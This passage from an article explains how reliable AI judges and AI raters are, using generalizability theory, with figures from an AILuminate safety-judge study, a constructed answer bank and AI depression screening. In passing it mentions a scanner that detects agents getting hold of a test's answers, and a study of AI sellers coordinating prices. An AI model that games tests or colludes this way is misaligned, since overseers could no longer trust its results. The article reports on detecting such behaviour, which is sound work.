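An ordinary correlation between two raters corresponds to the first row, because both raters score the same task. Raters agreed most on emails, with a coefficient of 0.85. But a student who answered one email well often did worse on the other, so a score on one email was a poor guide to the student's general ability. The coefficient therefore falls to 0.54 when the task is treated as random. Adding raters wouldn't help, because they would all score the same email. Safety evaluators face the same problem when they test an AI system in only one scenario but want to know how it behaves in general.

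Adding AI raters didn't always improve reliability either. For emails, one person plus one AI model gave more reliable scores than one person plus two AI models, because a plain average gave the AI scores half the weight with one model and two thirds with two.

The gap between 0.81 and 0.71 is weak evidence about current AI judges. The seven models ranged from GPT-3.5 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all now old. Song and colleagues treated them as random draws from one pool, so 0.71 describes AI raters picked at random from a very mixed group. A team that chose its best model might do better. Both figures are based on 30 students, and the human figure is based on just two raters.

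### From single labels to an average

Many safety benchmarks don't aim to rank replies at all. They report an average, such as the share of replies that are safe, and evaluators need to know how far that average would move if they repeated the work with other items and other raters. In the simple design,

variance of the average = item / N + rater / n + residual / (N × n)

where N is the number of items and n the number of raters. Differences between items were the signal in the coefficients, but here they are a source of error, because another sample of items would have a somewhat different average. The table uses the components from the worked example.

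| Design | Item term | Rater term | Residual term | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 items, 1 rater | 0.00040 | 0.0100 | 0.00050 | 0.104 |
| 1,000 items, 1 rater | 0.00004 | 0.0100 | 0.00005 | 0.100 |
| 100 items, 4 raters | 0.00040 | 0.0025 | 0.00013 | 0.055 |

Labeling ten times as many items hardly reduces the standard error, because a rater's strictness carries over to the new ones. Only adding raters reduces this source of error. Rater strictness accounts for a tenth of the variance of a single label but 92% of the variance of the average over 100 items.

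### Three judges on 141 replies

AILuminate, a benchmark from the AI consortium MLCommons, tests whether AI systems respond safely to prompts in 12 hazard categories, such as hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) used generalizability theory to study how much the benchmark's results depend on the judging. Messing is affiliated with MLCommons and New York University.

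The items were 141 replies from four AI systems to 36 of the benchmark's prompts. Three AI judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) labeled every reply safe or unsafe. Each judge labeled each reply eight times under every combination of five instruction wordings and three temperatures (the setting that controls how random a model's output is). This produced 360 verdicts per reply and 50,760 in all, and cost about $12. Of the verdicts, 94% were "safe", and the judges were unanimous on most replies.

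Differences in overall strictness between judges on the panel account for 43.8% of the variance of the average score, the item-by-judge interaction for 16.7%, and prompt wording for less than 0.5%. For a single verdict, the largest component in Messing's figures is the item-by-judge interaction, at 43.9% (the similarity to 43.8% is a coincidence), followed by run-to-run noise at 28% and differences between items at 18%.

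The two sets of figures are compatible because averaging divides the item-by-judge variance by the number of items times the number of judges (141 × 3 = 423), but divides the variance from overall strictness by only the number of judges (3). The published shares imply that overall strictness needs to account for only about 0.8% of the variance of a single verdict to account for 43.8% of the variance of the average. The judges' overall strictness therefore hardly matters for deciding whether one reply is safe, but the single-verdict figures alone would understate its effect on a reported safety rate.

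Of the 13 prominent benchmarks and annotation studies that Messing surveyed, most report no standard error or confidence interval, and the rest generally account only for the choice of items. For AILuminate, Messing calculated an items-only standard error for each of the 45 combinations of judge, wording and temperature. On average, it was 43% smaller than one that included the other sources of variance. The 95% interval based on it contained the average over all combinations only 80% of the time, compared with 93% for the wider interval. In a simulation, the items-only interval contained the true value 45% of the time with 20 items but only 5% with 2,000, because adding items narrowed the interval around an average that was off by a constant amount. Messing set the effects of judge, wording and temperature to similar sizes in the simulation to make the pattern easy to see, so its percentages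 don't apply to AILuminate.

### More judges or more items

An evaluator who asks one judge for each verdict once, using one wording, needs 141 calls. Messing projects that using three judges and three wordings would cut the standard error by 49% but require nine times as many calls. Increasing to five wordings and eight repetitions would require 120 times as many calls as the original design and reduce the standard error by only about another 3%.

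A standard error 49% lower means 74% less variance, since 1 − 0.51² = 0.74. Tripling the number of judges can remove at most two thirds of any component, so some of the reduction must come from the components that shrink ninefold, which are run-to-run noise and the judges' different reactions to the same wording. Extra wordings therefore help when evaluators combine them with extra judges, even though wording contributes very little on its own.

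How much adding items helps depends on whether the judges are treated as random or fixed. Messing treats items and wordings as random, because the benchmark could have used others, and judges as fixed, because there is no natural population of judges to sample from. Doubling the number of items would reduce the variance of the average by 17.8% according to the main text, but by 38.7% according to the supplement. The supplement's formula has no term for the judges' overall strictness, which probably explains much of the gap. Omitting that term is correct if the same three judges will always score the benchmark, because evaluators then want that panel's average, but it is wrong if another laboratory might run the benchmark with a different judge and compare the results.

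### How far the split carries over to other judges

Messing chose the three judges on purpose, so they are not a random sample. Even if they were, the 95% interval for a variance estimated from three values would run from about a quarter of the estimate to 40 times the estimate. Kishore's simulated data also have three models, and the interval for differences in their strictness runs from 0.02 to 4.1 around an estimate of 0.077. The 43.8% is therefore good evidence that these three judges differ in strictness, but it doesn't reliably show how much AI judges differ in general.

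Messing tested other panels on 24 of the items. The table shows shares of the variance of a single verdict.

| Panel | Item × judge | Overall strictness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23.8% | 0.1% |
| GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 | 60.6% | 4.0% |
| GPT-oss-120b, Gemma 4, DeepSeek v3.2 | 28.3% | 0.3% |

Messing takes the second row as evidence that the judges did not disagree merely because the original panel mixed strong and weak models, since three of the strongest models disagreed most. With only 24 items, a few contested replies could account for much of the difference. But if the second row held for all 141 items, the choice of judge would matter more with better judges. Overall strictness would contribute about nine times as much to the variance of the average as the item-by-judge interaction (4.0 × 141 / 60.6 = 9.3).

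The shares also depend on the items. For the original panel, the item-by-judge share was 43.9% on the full set but 23.8% on these 24 replies, so an evaluator can't assume either number holds for another benchmark.

The estimated share of variance from prompt wording is small, but an AI model wrote the alternative wordings as close paraphrases of one instruction. Instructions that different researchers wrote independently would probably vary more, and Messing describes the estimate as a lower bound.

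### Linear models for yes-or-no verdicts

The split treats each verdict as the number 0 or 1 and adds up effects in percentage points. This makes the projections simple, but it is least accurate when nearly all verdicts are the same, as they are here. A logistic model instead measures effects in log odds, where a change from 98% to 99% safe is about as large as a change from 50% to 67%. When Messing fitted such a model to the single verdicts, the item-by-judge share rose from 44% to 87%. This interaction was the largest component in both models, but its share depends as much on the scale as on the judges.

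The logistic model is a generalized linear mixed model, a type of model that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) discusses in its publication AI 800-3. *New Report*, NIST's February 2026 summary, calls these models "one promising approach" but doesn't require evaluators to use them. More broadly, it recommends that evaluators use an explicit statistical model, say which quantity they are estimating and disclose their assumptions.

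NIST distinguishes two quantities that evaluators often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the questions in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. In generalizability theory, questions are a fixed facet for benchmark accuracy and a random facet for generalized accuracy. Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider, so two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

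The institute tested its methods on 22 language models and three benchmarks whose questions have known answers. The mixed models split the variance into differences between questions and inconsistency in answers to the same question. For example, a group of language models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning problems, but their answers to the same question were more consistent for problems about tables than for problems about formal logic.

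NIST's two-part split has no component for the judge. A benchmark with known answers may not need one, but AILuminate does. An evaluator who applied the split to one AI judge's verdicts would miss the largest source of variance in the average. The same family of models can include judges as another facet, so evaluators can fix this within NIST's approach by collecting verdicts from several judges.

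### Precision without a correct answer

None of these models can show which judge is right. In the AILuminate analysis, Messing didn't compare the verdicts with human labels, so a judge that lowered the average might have been too strict or the only one to detect real violations. In either case, averaging its verdicts with those of two lenient judges would make the safety rate more stable.

Messing did have human labels for a different task, in which AI judges and nine people decided which country a reply about state institutions favored. On the 50 replies with a majority label from the people, a single combination of judge, wording and temperature matched that label 77.7% of the time on average, with a range from 66% to 84%. Averaging over judges and temperatures matched it 80% of the time, more often than 73% of the single combinations did. This is a useful gain for someone who would otherwise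 pick a judge arbitrarily, but some single combinations did better still, and evaluators need reference labels to find them.

An error that all judges share is harder to notice, because it raises the reliability coefficient. Kishore built one into the simulated data by making every AI model reward longer requests more than the human raters did. The average of three models and four wordings still had a generalizability coefficient of 0.93, a correlation of 0.88 with the human average and almost the same mean score as the humans. The bias appeared only when Kishore compared the gap between AI and human scores with the length of each request. For each standard deviation of length, the AI average rose by 0.23 points more than the human average, and the G-study had counted this bias as part of the real differences between requests.

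## A constructed answer bank: reliability figures that describe the items

Correct labels would show which judge is right, but human labels contain errors. Researchers can avoid this problem by constructing the items so that they know each correct label in advance. In safety work they often have to construct items anyway, because real violations are rare. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) describes a scanner that checks whether an agent got hold of a test's answers instead of solving the task. Human graders found very few such cases in all but one of the benchmarks used for development, so the researchers generated synthetic ones. The scanner flagged almost every transcript in which a model had been told to reveal its access to the answers, for example by announcing it, but the researchers considered these transcripts much less realistic.

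Whoever constructs the items decides how many violations each contains and how obvious they are. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows that these decisions can change a reliability coefficient far more than the judge's errors do.

Zhu's items are short answers to science questions, such as how a refrigerator works. The argument still applies to constructed safety items, such as whether an agent deleted a file, because it depends on how the coefficients are calculated, and the formulas are the same for any subject. However, the judge's error rates apply only to the science answers.

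### Answers with known labels

Zhu wrote a checklist of ten elements for each of 15 questions, where each element is one claim that an answer might contain. Zhu then constructed 14 answers to each question, 210 in all, by including a random subset of the elements. Each missing element had a 65% chance of being replaced by a distractor, a sentence on the same subtopic that makes a different claim. The reference label for every element is therefore correct by construction, and an answer's score is the number of elements it contains.

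Claude Haiku 4.5, the AI judge, decided whether each answer contained each element. One answer about the refrigerator contained five of the ten elements. It also contained a distractor, which falsely claimed that evaporation releases heat into the interior, and the judge correctly marked the element about evaporation as absent. But the judge marked the expansion valve as present, although the answer never mentions a valve, so it scored the answer 6 instead of 5.

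The judge returned ten readable verdicts for each of 180 answers, and Zhu's main results leave out the other 30. Of those 1,800 verdicts, 85 (4.72%) were wrong. Zhu had deliberately made the answers harder to judge because, on an earlier version, scores from judges in the same model family correlated almost perfectly with the correct scores, which left no errors to study.

### KR-20

The Kuder-Richardson coefficient, KR-20, measures how consistently the yes-or-no elements of a checklist rank the answers. It is high if answers that contain one element also tend to contain the others. With K elements,

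KR-20 = K / (K − 1) × (1 − sum of the elements' variances / variance of the total scores)

An element that appears in a share p of the answers has a variance of p(1 − p). If the elements appeared independently, the variance of the total scores would equal the sum of the elements' variances, and KR-20 would be 0. When elements tend to appear together, the total scores vary more and KR-20 rises.

KR-20 is Cronbach's alpha for elements that score 0 or 1 (Lee and Harris, 2025, *Reliability in Educational Measurement*). It is also the generalizability coefficient for a design that applies every element to every answer (Brennan, 2003, *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory*). The elements are the only facet in that design. One judge with one set of instructions produced all the verdicts, so there is no variance component for the judge.

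On the reference labels, each element appears in about 55% of the answers. The ten variances add up to about 2.47, and the variance of the total scores is 4.67, so

KR-20 = 10 / 9 × (1 − 2.47 / 4.67) = 0.52

The exact figure is 0.5231. On the judge's verdicts, it is 0.5223.

Labels without a single error give 0.52, so someone who took this value for the judge's reliability would think a perfect judge was poor. The value is low because an answer that contains one element is only slightly more likely to contain another. The average correlation between elements is 0.098. The formula for the reliability of an average of several raters, with elements in place of raters, also gives 10 × 0.098 / (1 + 9 × 0.098) = 0.52.

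Zhu leaves open whether the judge's errors affect KR-20. The 95% interval for the difference between the two values runs from −0.073 to 0.074, so a moderate effect in either direction is possible.

### Restriction of range

Zhu simulated banks of 210 answers (a bank is the set of answers that a judge scores) to separate the effect of the items from that of the judge. Each answer had its own probability of containing any given element. This probability was 50% for every answer when the spread was 0, and ranged from 10% to 90% when the spread was 0.8. The simulated judge then reversed each label with a fixed probability. The table gives the average KR-20 over 60 simulations.

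| Spread of the bank | No errors | 4.72% errors | 10% errors | 20% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.000 | 0.007 | −0.011 | 0.015 |
| 0.2 | 0.111 | 0.098 | 0.062 | 0.068 |
| 0.4 | 0.366 | 0.317 | 0.253 | 0.174 |
| 0.6 | 0.575 | 0.522 | 0.451 | 0.325 |
| 0.8 | 0.722 | 0.679 | 0.608 | 0.457 |

At the real judge's error rate of 4.72%, changing only the design of the bank raises KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68. In the most varied bank, raising the error rate from zero to 4.72% lowers KR-20 by only 0.04.

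The reason becomes clear from the correlation between two elements, which in this simulation is

correlation = (spread² / 3) × (1 − 2 × error rate)²

The bank determines the spread and the judge determines the error rate, but KR-20 depends only on the product. A more varied bank can therefore exactly offset a worse judge. For example, a spread of 0.6 with 10% errors and a spread of 0.8 with 20% errors both give a correlation of 0.0768, and so an expected KR-20 of 0.45.

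The same thing would happen with planted violations. Suppose a team constructs transcripts that can each contain up to ten kinds of violation, all equally common. If every number of violations from zero to ten occurs equally often, KR-20 on a perfect judge's labels is 0.83. If the team plants only three to seven in each transcript, again equally often, the same judge's KR-20 is −0.28.

Psychologists call this restriction of range. Wang and De Boeck (2022) explain in *Understanding the role of subpopulations and reliability in between-group studies* that the same measure has lower reliability in a more homogeneous group. For the same reason, kappa falls when violations become rare. Lee and Harris therefore describe reliability as "not a constant property of an assessment".

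Corrections for a restricted range don't restore the precision lost in a narrow sample. Fife, Mendoza and Terry (2012), in *The Assessment of Reliability Under Range Restriction*, simulated yes-or-no test data and compared KR-20 with two other estimators, with and without corrections. All of them became less precise as the range narrowed, by more than the smaller sample size could explain.

A low coefficient is not always a reason to change the items, either. Wang and De Boeck show that a homogeneous population lowers reliability but makes a difference between two group averages easier to detect. Suppose the error variance is 1 and each group has 100 members. If the true variance within the groups falls from 4 to 1, reliability falls from 0.80 to 0.50, but the standard error of the difference also falls, from 0.32 to 0.20.

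### Errors that raise the coefficient

The simulated judge made its errors independently, which lowers KR-20. When Zhu applied independent errors to the reference labels at the real judge's rates, KR-20 averaged 0.470. The real judge's KR-20 was 0.522, higher than all but 1.7% of the simulated values.

It was higher because the real errors clustered. Three of the 13 questions with usable answers had 46 of the 85 errors, and errors also tended to fall on the same answers. If a judge wrongly accepts three elements in one answer and none in the next, it widens the gap between their totals by three points. KR-20 treats that extra spread as a real difference between the answers. In the extreme case, a judge could toss a coin once per answer and mark all ten elements as present or all ten as absent. About half its verdicts would be wrong, but KR-20 would be 1. Lee and Harris make the general point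 for exam scores that variance due to bias is grouped with true-score variance and therefore increases reliability.

The values 0.5223 and 0.5231 are thus nearly identical partly by coincidence. The judge's figure would have been lower if the errors had been scattered rather than clustered.

*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) treats a very high coefficient of this kind as grounds for doing without human raters. The study tested whether AI agents that sell goods in a simulated market coordinate on prices. GPT-4.1-mini rated each of 500 rounds ten times for signs of coordination. Cronbach's alpha, calculated with the ten runs in place of checklist elements, was 0.995, and the paper concludes that "meaningful judgment reliability can be achieved without human raters" if the prompt is well calibrated.

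That figure is for the sum of ten runs. The corresponding value for a single run is about 0.95, close to the Krippendorff's alpha of 0.948 that the paper also reports. A misreading that the model repeats in all ten runs raises both figures. Both would also have been lower if the rounds had differed less in how much the sellers coordinated.

Zhu reviewed four recent papers on evaluating AI judges and found a similar interpretation in one of them. Choi and colleagues treated any model whose reliability fell short of 0.7 as unfit for judging, although their coefficient also depends on how much the scored samples vary. Feuer and colleagues, in another of the four, compared Cronbach's alpha across judges on a single benchmark. This keeps the items constant, but the judge with the highest alpha need not be the most accurate, because clustered errors may have raised its alpha. Zhu acknowledges that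 four papers are too few to show how common the mistake is.

### Pass marks

Evaluators often turn a score into a decision, such as passing every answer that contains at least five elements. Generalizability theory has a version of the dependability coefficient for this purpose, which Brennan writes as

index = (T + D²) / (T + D² + E)

where T is the variance of the universe scores, D is the distance between the average score and the pass mark, and E is the error variance. It lies between 0 and 1, so readers could easily take it for the share of correct decisions. The table compares it with the judge's actual pass/fail accuracy. The last two columns give Livingston-Lewis accuracy, another statistic that needs no reference labels.

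| Pass mark | Judge's actual accuracy | Index, judge | Index, reference labels | Livingston-Lewis, judge | Livingston-Lewis, reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.961 | 0.741 | 0.676 | 0.882 | 0.846 |
| 5 | 0.928 | 0.600 | 0.543 | 0.812 | 0.781 |
| 6 | 0.900 | 0.516 | 0.541 | 0.759 | 0.750 |
| 7 | 0.917 | 0.608 | 0.673 | 0.750 | 0.769 |

The judge made 90 to 96% of the decisions correctly, but its index is between 0.52 and 0.74. Even the reference labels, which represent a scorer that never errs, have an index of only 0.54 to 0.68.

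Part of the explanation is that the index treats the ten elements as a sample from a larger set of claims that the checklist could have contained, and counts variation from the choice of elements as error. At a pass mark of 5, T is about 2.43 for the reference labels, D² is 0.23 and E is 2.24, all in squared elements, so the index is 2.66 / 4.90 = 0.54. All of the 2.24 comes from the choice of elements, because the labels contain no scoring errors.

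The index also measures squared distances from the pass mark instead of counting decisions. With a pass mark of 5, an answer whose score drops from 9 to 7 still passes, but its squared distance from the mark falls from 16 to 4. Brennan derives the index from a framework in which the analyst chooses how to measure agreement between two scores. An analyst who gives 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch, then corrects for chance, gets Cohen's kappa. Multiplying the two scores' distances from the pass mark, without that correction, gives this index.

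At pass marks of 4 and 5, the judge has a higher index than the error-free labels. The judge is lenient, and its scores average 5.97 when the correct average is 5.51. This moves the average further from both pass marks, which increases D². An evaluator who relied on the index would rate the judge more highly because of its bias.

Livingston-Lewis accuracy is easy to misread because it is a probability of correct classification. Livingston and Lewis (1993), in *Estimating the Consistency and Accuracy of Classifications Based on Composite Scores*, designed the method to estimate, from one form of a test, how many test takers are placed on the correct side of a cut-off. In their evaluation, the estimates were within one percentage point of the actual value in most cases. The correct side is the one on which the test taker's true score falls, and for Zhu's checklists the true score is the share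 of all possible elements that an answer satisfies. Ten elements are a small sample, so even the error-free labels get only 0.75 to 0.85. This figure is useful to an exam board that wants to know whether students would pass another version of the exam, but an evaluator who wants to know whether the judge applied this checklist correctly needs the 0.90 to 0.96.

### Coefficients on the reference labels

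Zhu proposes calculating every coefficient twice, once on the judge's verdicts and once on the reference labels. An error-free rater would get the second value on the same items, so it shows how much of a low figure comes from the answer bank. The second calculation takes one more line of code once the labels exist.

This check is most useful as a warning against blaming the judge. A judge whose coefficient matches the error-free value may still make many errors, because the effects of clustered and scattered errors on it can cancel out. The comparison is also less reliable when people supplied the reference labels, because their mistakes affect the supposedly error-free value.

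Zhu also lists the statistic that suits each question an evaluator might ask:

| Question | Statistic | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| How often is the judge's pass/fail decision correct? | Accuracy against the reference labels | Reference labels |
| Where does the judge err, and in which direction? | Rates of false acceptance and false rejection for each checklist line | Reference labels |
| Do the decisions depend on how the instructions are worded? | Variance component for wording | Verdicts under several wordings |
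| Do the checklist elements rank answers consistently? | KR-20 | One set of verdicts |
| Would an answer still pass with other elements? | Livingston-Lewis accuracy and consistency | One set of verdicts |

One set of verdicts is enough to answer the questions about the checklist and the answers, but every question about the judge requires reference labels or several wordings. Zhu asks evaluators who report a reliability coefficient to also give the number of elements, answers and questions, the standard deviation of the correct scores, and the average correlation between elements, so that readers can tell how varied the bank was.

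The error rates are the most useful result for anyone who plans to use this judge. It accepted 84 of the absent elements (10.4%) and rejected one of the present elements (0.1%). At a pass mark of 5, it got 13 of the 180 decisions wrong, and at least 12 of those were passes that should have been failures.

How much such leniency matters in a safety evaluation depends on whether the checklist lists required safeguards or violations. Wrongly marking a safeguard as present, such as asking a distressed user about suicidal thoughts, can let an unsafe reply pass, while wrongly marking a violation as present is a false alarm.

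A team can also use the rates for each line to decide what to fix. Five of the 130 checklist lines had 25 of the 85 errors, so a team could begin by rewriting those. Kappa for each line would be a poor substitute. In *Autorubric* (2026), an AI judge graded chemistry answers against checklists, and kappa was −0.385 on a line for partly correct explanations. *Autorubric* could explain that value only by looking at the direction of the errors, which showed that the judge tended to give credit where the human grader had not.

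### One judge and one set of instructions

The error rates come from one model and depend on which judge Zhu used, unlike the simulation and the formulas. Answers to the same question share a checklist, so the effective sample is 13 questions, not 180 answers. The 95% interval for the false acceptance rate is 5.5% to 15.5%.

The task was probably also easier than most real ones. Each element was worded identically in every answer that contained it, so the judge's task was closer to finding a sentence than to deciding whether a claim was true. Violations in agent transcripts rarely match the wording of a rubric, and Zhu expects a realistic rubric to produce more errors.

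The 30 unreadable outputs could also change the judge's measured accuracy. Two questions lost all their answers this way, and it is unclear whether the judge refused, ran out of space or used the wrong format. At a pass mark of 5, accuracy falls from 0.928 to 0.795 if every unreadable output counts as a wrong decision, or to 0.852 if each one counts as a failed answer. A team that uses a judge to approve replies needs a rule for such cases and should include them in the accuracy it reports.

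Zhu never varied the judge's instructions, so did not measure how much the verdicts depend on them. Repeating the same instructions would measure only stability, and in a pilot with 20 answers, the judge gave the same scores both times. Zhu instead proposes having the judge score all 210 answers under three different wordings, but three is too few for a precise result. In 200 simulated studies where the true variance from wording was about 0.18, the estimates of that variance had a standard deviation of also about 0.18, and the dependability coefficient for a single wording mostly fell between 0.67 and 0.99. A study that varied only the wording could also miss a larger source of variance, since Messing found that the AILuminate average depended far more on the choice of judge than on the wording of the instructions.

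## 880 AI raters of depression: consistent scores, different decisions

Besides choosing a model, anyone who uses a language model as a rater has to word the instructions, pick an answer format and decide how to convert the answers into a score. Lin (2026), in *Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient*, varied all of these at once and checked whether the resulting raters flagged the same people as likely to be depressed.

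Developers already use automated ratings to decide which users may be at risk. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that can alert a friend or relative if a user seems in serious danger of self-harm. An automated system first detects worrying conversations, and trained people review them before any alert goes out. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) estimates from company data that more than a million users a week discuss suicide or self-harm. If changing the rater moved only 1% of them across the threshold, it would affect 10,000 people a week. Lin studied depression and didn't test OpenAI's system, but in both cases a score and a cut-off decide who gets attention.

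### One interview, 880 ratings

The study used 189 research interviews in which adults talked to an animated interviewer that a person controlled from another room. Before the interview, each participant filled in the PHQ-8, a questionnaire about how often they had experienced eight symptoms of depression in the past two weeks. Total scores range from 0 to 24, and 10 is the usual threshold for further assessment. Of the 189 participants, 57 (30.2%) scored 10 or higher.

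The AI raters completed the same questionnaire from the transcripts. Each rater was one combination of

- 11 open-weight models with about 1 to 21 billion parameters;
- five wordings of the instructions;
- the participant's speech alone or the whole conversation;
- four answer formats: digits, letters, letters in reverse order, or one overall score instead of eight symptom ratings;
- the model's most likely answer or an average of the possible answers, weighted by their probabilities.

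This makes 11 × 5 × 2 × 4 × 2 = 880 raters. Lin fixed the main analysis before comparing any ratings with the questionnaire, then repeated it once on 86 new interviews from the same laboratory. The new interviews used an automated interviewer and automatic transcripts.

### How much of the score comes from the person

Lin used generalizability theory to split the variance in scores from the 330 raters that rated participants by summing eight probability-weighted symptom ratings. Stable differences between participants accounted for 10.5% of the variance and the choice of model for 30.0%. Another 15.8% arose because changing the answer format shifted some models' scores more than others'. In the new interviews, participants accounted for 13.0% and models for 26.2%.

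The dependability of a single configuration is the participants' share of the total variance, 0.105 or about 0.11, because no scores have been averaged. The table shows the dependability that averaging would achieve if the raters also read both versions of each transcript.

| Scores averaged over | Generalizability | Dependability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 model, 1 wording, 1 format | 0.37 | 0.11 |
| 1 model, 5 wordings, 3 formats | 0.49 | 0.17 |
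| 11 models, 1 wording, 1 format | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| 11 models, 5 wordings, 3 formats | 0.85 | 0.55 |

With one version of the transcript, the values in the last row fall to 0.82 and 0.53. Averaging 165 scores per person therefore ranks people fairly well, but the level of those averages is still uncertain. By Lin's variance components, about three quarters of the remaining error shifts everyone's score up or down together. A clinic that always used the same 165 combinations could treat them as fixed and ignore this shift when comparing its own patients. Before applying a threshold of 10, it would still have to find out how far its averages were from the questionnaire scores.

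Some of the wordings weren't equivalent. One told the model to count any symptom the participant hadn't mentioned as absent, and another told it to use tone and evasions as clues. By Kishore's rule that a rewording must not change the criteria, these are different instruments, so the variation between them isn't purely rater error. But the result doesn't depend on these wordings. With one neutral wording, one format and one version of the transcript, the choice of model still explained 3.0 times as much variance as the participants did.

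The 10.5% also depends on who took part, and it would probably be lower still in a group with fewer depressed people.

### Why the usual checks looked good

The median Cronbach's alpha was 0.91, which many evaluators would call excellent. This means a rater's eight symptom ratings tended to rise and fall together. But across raters, alpha's correlation with accuracy was 0.02. Lin suggests that a model can form one overall impression of a person and base all eight ratings on it, whether or not the impression is right. Errors that cluster like this also raised the reliability coefficient of Zhu's science judge. Alpha was more informative when Lin compared configurations of the same model, with a median correlation with accuracy of 0.51 in the first set of interviews and 0.34 in the second.

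Lin measured accuracy by the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen participant who reached the questionnaire's threshold gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one who didn't, with ties counting as half. Random scoring would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. The median AUC was 0.75, and 540 of the 880 raters had an AUC of at least 0.70.

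Yet two raters drawn at random from those 540 made opposite screening decisions for 40% of participants. Expected disagreement with two labels can't exceed 0.50, so Krippendorff's alpha for the 540 raters' decisions is at most 1 − 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.20. The full set of 880 raters didn't agree unanimously on any participant. Half of them classified one person as positive whose questionnaire score was 5, well below the threshold.

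The AUC doesn't reflect this because it depends only on the order of the scores. Adding five points to everyone's score leaves the AUC unchanged but moves many people over the threshold. Lin illustrates this with typical configurations of two models, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, whose AUCs were 0.81 and 0.80. The last three rows of the table are calculated from Lin's counts.

| Per 100 people, 30 of them positive on the questionnaire | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
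|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 24 | 80 |
| Positives missed | 14 | 1 |
| False alarms | 8 | 51 |
| Raw agreement with the questionnaire | 0.78 | 0.48 |
| Kappa with the questionnaire | 0.44 | 0.16 |

Kappa differs between these two raters, but a clinic couldn't tell from it that the rater with the higher kappa misses almost half the positives. Lin picked this pair because it was the most extreme of its kind. More typically, two raters with AUCs of at least 0.70 and within 0.02 of each other differed by 28 percentage points in the share of people they flagged.

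A rater's offset is how much higher, on average, it scored people's depression than the questionnaire did. Offset closely predicted the share of people a rater flagged (R² = 0.91), partly because both are calculated from the same scores. Near the middle of the range, an extra point of offset meant 13 more people flagged per 100. Small changes in setup produced large offsets. When Lin reversed the answer letters so that A meant "nearly every day" instead of "not at all", the share flagged changed by a median of 21 percentage points across models, and by 85 in one model.

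### How many people and which people

Two raters can disagree because one flags more people, or because they flag different people. Lin separates the two with an identity:

disagreement = difference in shares flagged + 2 × the smaller one-sided disagreement

Suppose rater A flags 80 of 100 people and rater B flags 24. If A also flagged all 24 of B's, they would disagree on 56 people, solely because A flags more people. If A flagged only 20 of B's 24, A alone would flag 60 people and B alone would flag four, so they would disagree on 64, or 56 + 2 × 4.

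For the raters with an AUC of at least 0.70, the difference in how many people they flagged accounted for 38 of the 40 percentage points. Lenient raters flagged nearly everyone that strict raters flagged, and many more people besides.

This makes the raters look more alike than they are, because a rater that flags 80% of people leaves few for a strict rater to flag alone. Lin therefore had each rater select its 57 highest-scoring participants, matching the number who had reached the questionnaire's threshold. Two raters with an AUC of at least 0.70 then disagreed on 18% of participants. About 17 of the 57 people each rater selected were not selected by the other, which corresponds to a kappa of 0.57. With one fixed configuration per model and no selection for accuracy, disagreement was 25%, which works out to a kappa of 0.41.

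When each rater could select only a tenth of the participants, disagreement between two raters fell to 9%, but 46% of the participants on each rater's list were missing from the other's. An evaluator who reported only raw agreement would have recorded an improvement from 82% to 91%.

The selection method also changed which participants the raters disagreed about. At the threshold of 10, almost half of all disagreements were about participants with few or no symptoms whom lenient raters had flagged. When all raters selected the same number of people, two raters disagreed about only 9% of the participants with few or no symptoms, but about 25 to 27% of those who had reached the questionnaire's threshold. So a clinic with a fixed number of appointments would give them to different depressed people depending on the rater.

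### What 40 labels can repair

Because most disagreement came from offsets, Lin tested whether a small set of local labels could remove it. In each of 200 random splits, Lin used 40 participants' questionnaire results to select raters with an AUC of at least 0.70 and reset their thresholds, then tested those raters on the remaining participants. Lin added this analysis after seeing the results from the new interviews, so it is exploratory.

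| Rule for resetting the threshold | Disagreement between raters | Accuracy | Median sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (keep 10) | 40% | 61% | 83% |
| Subtract the average offset | 18% | 75% | 39% |
| Linear regression | 16% | 75% | 42% |
| Flag the same share as among the 40 | 20% | 75% | 56% |
| Catch at least 80% of positives among the 40 | 27% | 68% | 78% |

Matching the share of people each rater flagged halved disagreement and raised accuracy from 61% to 75%. In the new interviews, accuracy rose from 59% to 75% and disagreement fell from 40% to 21%, so about one person in five still got a different decision from a different rater. Using 80 labels instead of 40 did not change this.

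The corrected raters' 75% accuracy was only slightly better than flagging nobody, which would be right for about 70% of participants. The uncorrected raters did worse than that. Median sensitivity also fell from 83% to 56%. The lower sensitivity might be acceptable for allocating scarce appointments but not for detecting suicide risk, where a team would more likely choose the last rule and accept more false alarms.

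The rule with the least disagreement doesn't necessarily make raters the most consistent, either. Linear regression flagged roughly 19% of people and matching flagged about 28%, so chance disagreement was lower under linear regression. Krippendorff's alpha is about 0.5 for both. This is much better than 0.20, but the raters still rank people in different orders, which no choice of threshold can change.

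The 40 labels also provided much of the information on their own. When estimating how many people in the whole group were depressed, adding the AI ratings to the labels changed the width of the confidence interval by only two percentage points. Lyu and Thompson (2026), in *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, found something similar for AI judges of workplace tasks. Calibration brought the judges' estimates of the share of acceptable replies to within 0.1 percentage points of the human figure, but a constant calculated without the judges was about as accurate.

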